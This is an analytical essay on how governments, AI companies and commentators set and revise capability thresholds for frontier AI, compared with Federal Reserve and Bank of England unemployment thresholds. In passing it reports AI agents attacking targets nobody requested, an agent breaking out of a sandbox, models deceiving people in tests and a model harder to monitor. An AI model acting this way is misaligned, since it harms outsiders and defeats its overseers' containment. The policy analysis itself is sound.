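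The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change some of the numbers in the law. Article 51, which sets the compute threshold for systemic risk, directs the Commission to amend that threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a legal measure that changes details of a law without a new vote on the law itself.

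1. The Commission drafts the change and consults experts appointed by the member states.
2. It adopts the act and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments.
3. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to block the act, and the Council needs a qualified majority. Neither can edit it.
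4. If neither objects, the new threshold becomes law.

This is much faster than passing a new law, but it still takes time. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds a year. A model that took 10²⁵ operations to train when the Commission sent its act would take about 5.8 × 10²⁴ six months later. The Commission should therefore choose a threshold for the date the act takes effect, not the date it is drafted.

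The Commission hasn't yet used this power, and the threshold is still the 10²⁵ that lawmakers chose in 2024. Keeping it there is defensible, because the figure is low enough to have remained more suitable than California's 10²⁶, and changing it would affect companies that had planned around it. The Act says the Commission "shall" change the threshold when necessary, which suggests a duty, but the Commission also decides when a change is necessary.

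The Commission can also depart from the compute threshold in individual cases. It can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if the model took less compute to train, either on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. An annex lists the factors it should consider, including the model's size, benchmark scores and number of business users in the EU. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission designates the model anyway, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

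The power lasts until August 2029 and then renews for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either can also revoke it earlier.

### California's yearly review

SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks, requires officials to review its definitions on a schedule but does not let them make changes themselves. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must assess recent developments and recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer", and "large frontier developer". A frontier model is currently one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a large frontier developer is a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million.

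Under the law, the department's definition should be simple, developers should be able to tell before training whether it applies, and outsiders should be able to verify that it does. The second criterion favours definitions based on compute over those based on test scores, which can't be measured before training. The department must also consult academics, industry and the open-source community, and follow any federal definition that suits the law's purposes.

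The department then sends a report to the legislature, which can ignore it. If lawmakers agree with the recommendations, they have to pass an ordinary bill, which would normally take effect the following January. A problem the department identifies in its first report would probably stay in the law until January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted for an urgent change. At the rate of improvement in the EU example, a model that took 10²⁶ operations at the start of that year would take a third as many by the end of it.

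A clear problem for the first review is that the definition of a frontier model excludes most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the strongest. A company that has trained, or begun to train, even one model above the threshold remains a frontier developer, so the law could still cover Anthropic. But the duty to publish a report at release applies only to frontier models.

A report due on a fixed date may change nothing, but nobody has to admit there is a problem before the review begins. The Commission can put off a delegated act indefinitely by deciding it isn't necessary yet, whereas anyone can see on January 2 whether California's department has reported.

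SB 53 also limits how companies revise their own conditions. A large developer must describe the thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic capabilities. If it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The company still chooses the thresholds, and pointing to competitors' weaker rules would count as a justification. But an unannounced revision of the kind Zhu documented could now break the law.

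### What companies promised governments in Seoul

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 promised governments that they would set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and monitor how close their models were to reaching them. If they couldn't keep a model's risks below the thresholds, they would not develop or deploy it. They were to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

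At the end of 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR's comparison of company policies, the main public one, covered twelve companies. Ten were among the original 16 signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two, Magic and Nvidia, signed later. Six original signatories don't appear: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Some of them may have published something that METR didn't count.

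Some published frameworks didn't fulfil the promise either. By METR's count, three of the twelve policies lacked capability thresholds for telling when a risk had become intolerable, and four didn't say when the company would stop.

The commitments call for input from a company's home government only "as appropriate", and they give no government the right to reject a threshold or penalise a company that doesn't set one. More than two dozen governments also said in Seoul that they would work on shared thresholds of their own in time for the Paris summit, but the declaration from that summit contained none.

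The promises still gave companies without a framework a reason to write one, and SB 53 later turned a similar promise into a legal duty for the largest developers in California. But no one was appointed to judge whether companies kept the original promises, and there was no penalty for breaking them, so a company that missed the deadline lost only some goodwill.

### Precursor traits in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

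By 2026, some US lawmakers wanted to put the thresholds into law. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office, quotes promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or pause, and presents the bill as a way to hold the companies to those promises.

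The bill has two capability triggers. One is superintelligence, which Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described as AI that "exceeds human cognition across domains" or is capable of destroying humanity. Sanders and Casar's own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets a lower bar. Under it, a system qualifies if its abilities "match or exceed" human ones across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it so that they did. A model only as good as a typical office worker at most desk jobs might meet that definition, depending on which humans the courts compared it with and how broad a range they required.

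The other trigger is a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six. They include the capacity to

- "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development,
- get around restrictions to hack into computers,
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons,
- deceive humans, and
- modify its own functions.

According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill would make it illegal to develop, own, fund or deploy a system with any one of the prohibited traits, even inside a company. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

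Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, argues that existing models already have these traits. Its best evidence is a press release in which the sponsors said that today's models can hack into computers by circumventing restrictions and "can automate research to build smarter AI". On a narrower reading, automating "the process" means doing all of the research without people, which no public model does. But the criterion of deceiving humans is much easier to meet, since models have done it in tests for years. On most readings, the list already covers the leading models.

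A threshold that every leading model has already passed is effectively a ban from the day the law takes effect. The sponsors may intend this, because they also want an immediate pause on advanced AI. Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause every AI system, but that is hard to guarantee when the list includes deception. The vagueness also matters more here than in a company's framework. *Reason* points out that the criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, so an engineer who misjudged the meaning of "greatly" could face prosecution.

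The ban on superintelligence would be permanent, but the pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had set rules and a process for reviewing models. That condition is easy to check, but it depends on the government's progress, not on evidence that AI has become safer. The pause could continue for years if Congress gave the department too little money or the Senate blocked its leaders, or end within months if the department wrote weak rules quickly.

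The bill has little chance in the current Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). In November, Casar said he wanted a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thought some Republicans might support. A single trigger would be easier to define well than six, but the existing text is a poor starting point because it uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it.

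### The White House accord

President Trump's administration has relied on voluntary agreements. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), they have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

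These dates are easy to check, but they aren't capability conditions. A company must hire an auditor by December 31 whatever its next model can do. The January standards could change this, for example by specifying which capabilities would require an auditor to report a model to the government. If the standards cover only staffing and procedure, the accord will make companies better organised but won't commit anyone to act on what a model can do.

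### Acting without a published trigger

The US government has also acted against particular models without first announcing a threshold. An executive order of June 2, 2026, called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and expressly ruled out a licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

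The framework might have explained what would lead to such an action, but the White House decided to keep it private. Only companies that might take part would know the details, according to Fortune's *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) that the companies had met officials in August to end the confusion over how the government would regulate frontier models. Because the framework was secret, it did little to end that confusion for anyone else. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups told the president that the framework "must be public". The administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information.

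Discretion has advantages. Officials could act within days, while the EU would need at least three months to change a numerical threshold. They could also respond to a danger that nobody had listed, which Anthropic could not do under its own policy when Mythos Preview turned out to be so good at hacking. And a company can't train a model to stay just below a threshold it doesn't know about.

Undisclosed conditions mainly hurt people who have to predict the government's next decision. A developer can't prepare safeguards for a condition it hasn't seen, and investors and customers can't tell whether a model they depend on will become unavailable for three weeks. Outsiders can't check whether the government treats two equally capable models alike, which matters when the companies have very different relationships with the White House. They also can't tell whether the models returned in July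 because Anthropic had fixed something, officials had changed their minds, or the two sides had made a deal.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing the exact questions in a weapons test would help weapon-makers and companies that wanted to train for the test. But the government could keep the questions private and still publish the threshold. After each action, it could also publish a short notice of which threshold the model had met and what the company had to do to get the model back.

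## Public figures and institutions that said what would change their minds

The White House kept its conditions secret, but other people who influence AI policy have stated theirs in essays, interviews and open letters. They can usually drop or reinterpret these positions whenever they like, because no committee or amendment rule prevents it. Still, outsiders can check whether they keep to a condition stated before the evidence arrives, which isn't possible with an explanation given afterwards, even if it is just as honest.

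### Amodei's two changes of mind

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, changed his position on AI policy twice in 2026. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, describes the view he had held until then. In 2023 and 2024, he expected AI to become dangerous but didn't know what form the danger would take or how to test for it. He thought detailed laws might create pointless work and miss the real risks, so he supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and test results. Lawmakers could use that information to write stricter rules if the risks became "more definite".

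In June, he wrote that "now the risks are clearly here", citing mainly the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. He called for mandatory outside testing of models above a compute threshold, and for giving the government power to block any that posed unacceptable risks.

Amodei had already stated a version of this condition in a January essay, where he wrote that more targeted laws should follow if "more definite" evidence of risk emerged. That phrase doesn't specify a danger or how much evidence is enough. Anthropic's own framework had no threshold for cyber capabilities, the kind that persuaded its chief executive.

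In the June essay, he also gave his next condition. Powerful AI might one day look "less like airplanes or automobiles and more like weaponizable nuclear materials", and governments might then need more aggressive measures, though he thought it was too early to design them.

Three months later, Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

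This was a large change from his January essay, in which he had called substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He had foreseen the first development in that essay, writing that AI might be only a year or two from autonomously building its next generation, but he hadn't promised to support a slowdown if that happened. The closest thing to an advance commitment was Anthropic's threshold for a doubling in the rate of AI progress, but a model that crossed it would have obliged the company to delay only in certain competitive situations.

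Amodei hadn't named anything like the Hugging Face incident as a reason to slow down either. In a note to the June essay, he wrote that when safety requirements are a fixed list, the ones that matter very little are likely to take up 95 percent of a company's compliance work, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list at all. That is a good argument against specifying safeguards years ahead, but a weaker one against naming warning signs. A warning sign such as "AI agents attack outsiders without being told to" would have covered the incident, and he could have written it without predicting any of the details.

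He did explain why he had rejected a slowdown before. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he asked what anyone would do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in significant ways, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. This helps explain why he changed his mind, and he could have named it in 2023 as a condition for supporting a slowdown.

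In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and was about to sell shares to the public. Others had doubted Amodei's sincerity before September. When Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American he thought Amodei wanted to "keep going full speed ahead".

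### The speed limit on self-improvement

On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the call for a slowdown into an outline for legislation. He still opposed a pause, partly because he believed that AI could be built safely, but said that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This condition depends entirely on what Anthropic's leaders believe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful work can make the risks very small. Outsiders can't tell what would overturn the belief without knowing what it is based on.

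The proposed speed limit would require a company that trains a new frontier model to wait before using it to improve later ones. Anthropic adopted a shorter wait as an experiment.

| Part | Proposed law | Anthropic's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A frontier model has "significantly greater capabilities" | A model "advances the frontier of capabilities" |
| Response | The company can't use it to make future frontier models more capable | The same |
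| Length of the wait | Perhaps 60 to 90 days at first | 14 days after training |
| Who can change the length | A qualified agency, which could extend it substantially | Anthropic, which may extend it over time |

The trigger depends on what "significantly" means. Anthropic's unreleased November model scored 186.3 on the company's internal capability index, 4.5 points above its September model and 10.5 above its August one. If "significantly" meant five points on that index, the wait would apply if regulators compared the new model with August's, but not with September's. A company could avoid the wait indefinitely by improving its models in small steps, unless the law measured each one against a fixed starting point.

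Even a strict version would have a limited effect, because research can continue with the previous model. If AI's contribution doubles the speed of research every 180 days, researchers who always use models 60 days behind the newest would work about 21 percent more slowly. A 14-day wait would slow them by about 5 percent.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By their estimate, his proposal would provide about a third of a year.

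Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reached similar results for the AI Futures Project. Lifland estimated that waiting 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and that waiting 14 days would delay it by about two weeks. The first estimate generously assumes that the wait would apply to every small improvement. The two analyses use the same underlying model, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Lifland still welcomed Anthropic's experiment, partly because it would give companies practice at waiting.

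Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was much less impressed. He compared the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thought Amodei was offering to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

Anthropic took other steps that required greater short-term sacrifices. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), it put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January, and promised a longer delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. It also paused the general release of new frontier models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that this pause lasts until the company's misuse filters improve. Both promises depend on conditions, but Anthropic decides whether they are met. Lifland's model suggests that the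 pretraining delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

### Altman and Brockman's limit relative to people

On the same day, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on superintelligence itself. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents these limits as a way to preserve individual agency and human control. Its two principles, as quoted by Downes (2026), are that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

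Constantin (2026) says in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's essay doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes thought the essay was a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because the essay does say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI had already reported that Astra was harder to monitor than an earlier model, so someone could start measuring how close models are to that limit. But until OpenAI says how much monitoring is enough, no measurement can show that a model has crossed it.

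A limit "relative to people" also requires a way to measure human ability. OpenAI favours perplexity, the measure of text prediction that Pachocki had proposed a week earlier. But Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next piece of a text than even fairly small language models of the time. On that measure, AI overtook people years ago, so a limit tied to human ability would need a different test.

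The human ability that AI is compared with can also change. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Altman as saying that the limits can rise "as human capabilities grow". If the limit were twice human ability on some test, and AI tools raised people's scores by half, the limit would rise to three times the original human score. If people's scores include help from AI, each new model could raise the limit for the next one.

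Altman and Brockman had made a similar proposal in May 2023, when they and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers might agree to limit growth in AI capability "to a certain rate per year". Three and a half years later, OpenAI has a measure and years of its own results, but it still hasn't specified the rate.

According to Constantin, OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models in September after one of its agents broke out of a sandbox. The company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". This is some evidence that OpenAI will accept a delay when something goes wrong, but it doesn't show that the company would stop at a limit set in advance if nothing had gone wrong yet.

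### Meta's qualitative change

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave a condition for withholding a model well before the company stopped publishing the weights of its leading models. In a podcast interview in April 2024, he said Meta wouldn't publish a model if there were "some qualitative change in what the thing is capable of" and the company felt that publishing it would be irresponsible. He also said he hadn't committed to "releasing every single thing that we do".

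The condition came with no test for whether it had been met, and Zuckerberg's other remark meant that Meta could keep a model private even without a qualitative change. Meta published a more specific policy in February 2025, with thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons. Two months later, it released the weights of two Llama 4 models.

Zuckerberg sounded more cautious that July, when he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He also told investors that sharing very large models might mainly help competitors. In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence group, without publishing the weights, though it said it hoped to open later versions.

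Meta didn't announce that Muse Spark had met Zuckerberg's condition. It reported that the model, as deployed, was within safe margins for the serious risks the company had tested. This doesn't prove that publishing the weights would have been safe, because a model that is safe on a company's own servers can be dangerous once anyone can modify it. But Meta didn't cite that risk as a reason for withholding the weights, and the commercial reason Zuckerberg had given investors would explain the decision just as well.

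The 2024 condition was a poor predictor of what Meta would do. Anyone who had relied on it would have expected Meta to keep publishing its best models until the company announced a dangerous change. Meta didn't break a promise, because Zuckerberg had left himself free to withhold a model for any reason.

### What would count against AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society, but gradually, because people and institutions take time to adopt a technology. They therefore want policymakers to build resilience, the ability to respond to harms nobody foresaw, instead of trying to prevent every harm.

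Few announcements from an AI company could count against this view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their thesis, just as a disappointing model shouldn't make anyone more confident in it. The thesis is about what happens between a new capability and its effects on society. AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is therefore not a counterexample, although it would have surprised most people in 2025.

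They did make some claims that evidence could contradict. They predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They also wrote that keeping AI under control without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard", and that AI developers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement.

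In May 2025, within weeks of the original essay, Schoenegger and colleagues reported an experiment in which people took a quiz for money while a chatbot or another person tried to influence their answers. The chatbot was more persuasive than people who were paid to succeed, including when it argued for wrong answers that cost the quiz-takers money. This comes close to contradicting the prediction, but the human persuaders weren't trained, and losing a small quiz bonus is much less serious than, say, giving away one's savings.

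AI was further from overturning the prediction about forecasting. In October 2025, expert forecasters were still ahead on ForecastBench, which compares AI models with people on questions about future events. ForecastBench projected that AI would catch up around the end of 2026. That wouldn't be enough to overturn the prediction, because AI would have to meaningfully outperform a team of experts with good tools.

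The Hugging Face incident is a bigger problem for the claim about control. OpenAI, a leading developer, failed to contain its own agents during a test, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that control is easy in practice. But OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards, so the incident doesn't show that control is impossible.

Narayanan and Kapoor also planned to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard into an early warning system that would identify when AI agents had crossed capability thresholds for transformative effects in various fields. They regarded crossing these thresholds as necessary but not always sufficient for those effects, and wrote that it would put their theses under much more strain. Publishing a threshold for each field, with a date by which they would expect effects if they were wrong, would make their position much easier to test.

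### The joint statement with authors of AI 2027

Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known opponents wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. In November 2025, the two published a joint statement with some of the scenario's authors. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it were developed and deployed in the near future. They also agreed that most existing benchmarks would probably saturate soon, that alignment was unsolved, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

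The joint statement gives two strongly opposed sides a shared condition, which is unusual. But Narayanan and Kapoor had written two months earlier that we wouldn't necessarily know whether someone had built AGI, even afterwards. If they are right, the two sides could still disagree about whether strong AGI exists after it arrives. The points about benchmarks and alignment are easier to check, but both sides already accept them, so checking them can't settle the argument.

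In the September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said their thesis would hold even if AI improved itself. Narayanan (2026) stated a clearer exception in a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, where he said the framework was correct "unless and until" there was some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

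Narayanan also discussed the exception in a note about Anthropic's data on how much of the company's work AI was doing. He argued that people can hand many tasks to AI without automating the whole process. Software companies, for example, had let AI write nearly all their code and still needed engineers. He added that even fully automating a process needn't speed up progress. But if AI could run the entire cycle of building its successor, people might lose the chances for oversight that keep them in control. He thought this closed loop was a better target for regulation than compute thresholds or superintelligence.

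By that standard, Anthropic's near-doubling of research speed doesn't overturn his position, because people still take part in the work. It does count against the 2025 judgement that developers were nowhere close to self-improvement. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) divides the opposing view into three claims: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very shortly afterwards. The evidence from 2026 supports the first claim most directly. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly dispute the third, which will be hard to test until the first two have come true.

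### A ban that lifts on safety and consent

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential modern AI researchers.

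Neither condition for ending the ban is about capability, so strong results from a model would not bring that end closer, and poor test scores would not exempt a company. Capability still matters to what the ban covers, since the statement describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A regulator would have to recognise an attempt to build such a system before the system existed.

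The statement also places the burden of proof on developers. If scientists are divided or the public is undecided, the ban continues. Altman and Brockman similarly want proof of safeguards and think society should decide how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The main difference is that their proposal lets companies keep building more capable models until someone sets the first limit.

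Public support is the easier condition to measure. In a survey of 2,000 American adults published with the institute's statement, 64 percent said that superhuman AI shouldn't be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or shouldn't be developed at all. Only 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development. Some of the 64 percent might accept superintelligence if scientists thought it was safe, so the survey is better evidence that support was lacking in 2025 than that it will always be lacking.

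Scientific consensus is harder to judge. If 80 percent of specialists thought a project was safe and 20 percent expected a catastrophe, readers might disagree about whether that was a broad consensus or a reason to keep the ban. Specialists may also be unable to agree that a system is safe if nobody is allowed to build it. A supporter could reply that researchers can test safety methods on weaker systems first, but the statement doesn't specify how much those tests would have to show. Like Narayanan and Kapoor's position, the statement would be easier to check if its supporters described a result they would accept.

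### Changing one's mind and committing to do so

A person can explain a change of mind well without having committed to it in advance. A good explanation describes the old view accurately, identifies the new evidence and shows why it matters. An advance commitment also limits what the person can do later, so it is most useful when they would rather not change their mind.

| Position | Committed in advance? | Explained the change? |
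|---|---|---|
| Amodei on binding regulation | Loosely, to act when the risks became more definite | Yes |
| Amodei on slowing down | No | Yes, in detail |
| Altman and Brockman on limits | Only to the general idea, since 2023 | Partly, with no reason given for a particular level |
| Meta on publishing weights | Loosely, while keeping the right to withhold a model anyway | Not in terms of its condition |
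| Narayanan and Kapoor on normal technology | In part, through predictions and the joint statement | In part, through Narayanan's argument about closed loops |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Yes, though without tests | The conditions haven't been met |

Amodei's September essay shows the difference most clearly. He explained himself better than most executives do, but he had predicted one of the two developments that convinced him in January. If he had thought AI had an 80 percent chance of soon speeding up its own development, seeing it happen should have raised his confidence by only 20 percentage points. Either he learned something more from seeing it, as he suggests by describing how useful current models are for safety research, or he could have reached much of the same conclusion in January.

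If he had written then that he would support a slowdown once AI was greatly speeding up its own development, other companies and lawmakers could have spent the next eight months preparing for one. In July, when Anthropic privately estimated that AI had almost doubled the speed of its research, they could also have asked him whether it was time to slow down.

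## Published thresholds in central banking and embryo research

AI developers began publishing capability thresholds in 2023, too recently for us to know how most of them will turn out. Central banks and embryo researchers have a longer record. Unemployment passed two central banks' thresholds in 2014, and embryo researchers came within a day or two of their limit in 2016.

### The Federal Reserve's 6.5 percent

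After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Federal Reserve cut its interest rate almost to zero and had little room to cut further. It could still make longer loans cheaper by persuading people that its own rate would stay low, a method called forward guidance. At first it said only in general terms how long the rate would stay low. From August 2011 it gave dates, the latest of which was the middle of 2015.

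On December 12, 2012, the Federal Reserve replaced the date in its interest-rate guidance with conditions. It expected to keep its rate near zero "at least as long as" unemployment stayed above 6.5 percent, its inflation forecast for one to two years ahead was no more than 2.5 percent, and people's longer-term expectations of inflation stayed steady (Federal Reserve, 2012).

According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee*, most officials preferred to tie the first interest rate rise to economic conditions rather than a date. One benefit was that the public could work out how good or bad economic news would change the timing. A few officials worried that people would mistake the numerical conditions for the bank's long-term goals, or expect a rise as soon as unemployment reached 6.5 percent.

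Unemployment was then 7.7 percent. In the Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2012), 16 of 19 officials forecast that unemployment would still be above 6.5 percent at the end of 2014, and 12 expected it to reach that level during 2015. It fell much faster, to 7.0 percent by December 2013, when the chairman, Ben Bernanke, announced that the rate would probably stay near zero "well past" the time unemployment fell below the threshold.

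In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Bernanke's Press Conference* (2013), a reporter asked Bernanke why he didn't pick another unemployment figure as a threshold. He replied that once unemployment was below 6.5 percent, officials wanted to look at hiring, resignations, vacancies, wages and how many people were in the labour force, which no single unemployment figure could capture.

Three months later, with unemployment at 6.7 percent, the bank dropped the number. The Federal Reserve (2014) said this didn't change its policy intentions. Bernanke's successor, Janet Yellen, explained the decision in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chair Yellen’s Press Conference* (2014). She said that while unemployment was above 6.5 percent, officials knew they were far from full employment and "wouldn't dream" of raising the rate unless inflation was a significant concern. As they got closer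 to their goal, they needed more information than one number provided. One official, Narayana Kocherlakota, dissented because he doubted that the new wording showed enough commitment to the 2 percent inflation target.

Unemployment fell to 6.3 percent in April 2014. The bank first raised its rate in December 2015, when unemployment was 5.0 percent.

The date the bank had abandoned, mid-2015, would have been a better guide. The first rate rise came about six months after that date, but more than a year and a half after unemployment passed the threshold. In December 2012, 13 of the 19 officials thought the first rise should come in 2015, and they were right about the year despite being badly wrong about unemployment. This was partly luck, and a fixed date can't adjust to economic news, but a precise condition can mislead people more than a rough forecast.

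### The Bank of England's 7 percent

The Bank of England adopted a similar threshold in August 2013. In the Bank of England's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013), its rate-setting committee announced that it intended to keep its rate at 0.5 percent at least until unemployment had fallen to 7 percent. Any of three "knockouts" would cancel the guidance:

- the committee thought that inflation 18 to 24 months ahead was more likely than not to be 2.5 percent or higher,
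- people's expectations of medium-term inflation were no longer steady enough, or
- a separate committee at the Bank judged that low rates posed a significant threat to financial stability, and that regulators couldn't contain it by other means.

These were exit clauses, and the one on inflation was unusually exact, but the Bank of England acknowledged that it gave only partial protection. The committee's inflation forecast depended on its estimate of how much room the economy had to grow, so if that estimate was wrong, the forecast might not give any warning.

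Unemployment was 7.8 percent when the guidance began. The Bank's governor, Carney (2013), told the finance minister that unemployment was as likely to reach the 7 percent threshold after the third quarter of 2016 as before. The New Statesman (2013) reported that by November the Bank saw a two-in-five chance of reaching it by the end of 2014. In February, the Bank of England's *Inflation Report* (2014) put unemployment at 7.1 percent and projected that it would reach the threshold by spring.

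In May, the Bank of England (2014) confirmed that unemployment had fallen below 7 percent in February. The Bank had thought the fall as likely as not to take more than three years, but it took about six months.

None of the knockouts had applied. The guidance lapsed as planned, and the Bank switched to new guidance it had published in February. The Bank would aim to use up the economy's spare capacity over two to three years. When rates did rise, they would probably rise gradually and stay well below their pre-crisis average of 5 percent.

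The Bank's next move was a cut, in August 2016, after Britain voted to leave the European Union. It reversed the cut in November 2017, when unemployment was 4.3 percent, and didn't raise its rate above 0.5 percent until August 2018.

### Permitting and compelling thresholds

Both banks insisted that their numbers were thresholds and not triggers, meaning that reaching them wouldn't force the banks to raise rates. Carney called 7 percent a "way station" where the committee would reassess the economy. A threshold of this kind lets whoever set it reconsider, but other thresholds require them to act.

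| | Permitting threshold | Compelling threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | "We won't do this until the number is reached" | "We must do this once the number is reached" |
| Example | The Bank of England's 7 percent | OpenAI's Critical level, which requires a halt to development until a safeguards standard exists |
| When it restricts the author | Before the threshold | After the threshold |
| How the author could break it | Raise rates at 7.4 percent although no knockout applies | Carry on developing the model without a standard |
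| Likely cost of a wrong measurement | A review that comes too early or too late | A needless halt, or a dangerous model without protections |

The central banks had promised only to wait until unemployment passed the thresholds before changing rates, so they kept their promises when they left rates alone after that. AI companies can't cite them as a precedent if they have promised to act at a threshold, because a company that reaches it and only reconsiders has broken its promise.

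The banks explained the distinction from the start but had trouble making it understood. The New Statesman wrote of "the magical 7 per cent figure", although reaching it wouldn't by itself change anything. The British MP Pat McFadden compared the Bank to an unreliable boyfriend in June 2014, after it had given shifting hints about when rates would rise.

### Why unemployment was a poor measure

The Bank of England had good reasons to choose unemployment, because most people understand it and statisticians publish it monthly and seldom revise it much. The published rate had a 95 percent margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points, so a reading of 7.1 percent was compatible with a true rate between 6.8 and 7.4 percent. That is precise by the standards of AI testing, but it left some doubt about whether unemployment had passed 7 percent.

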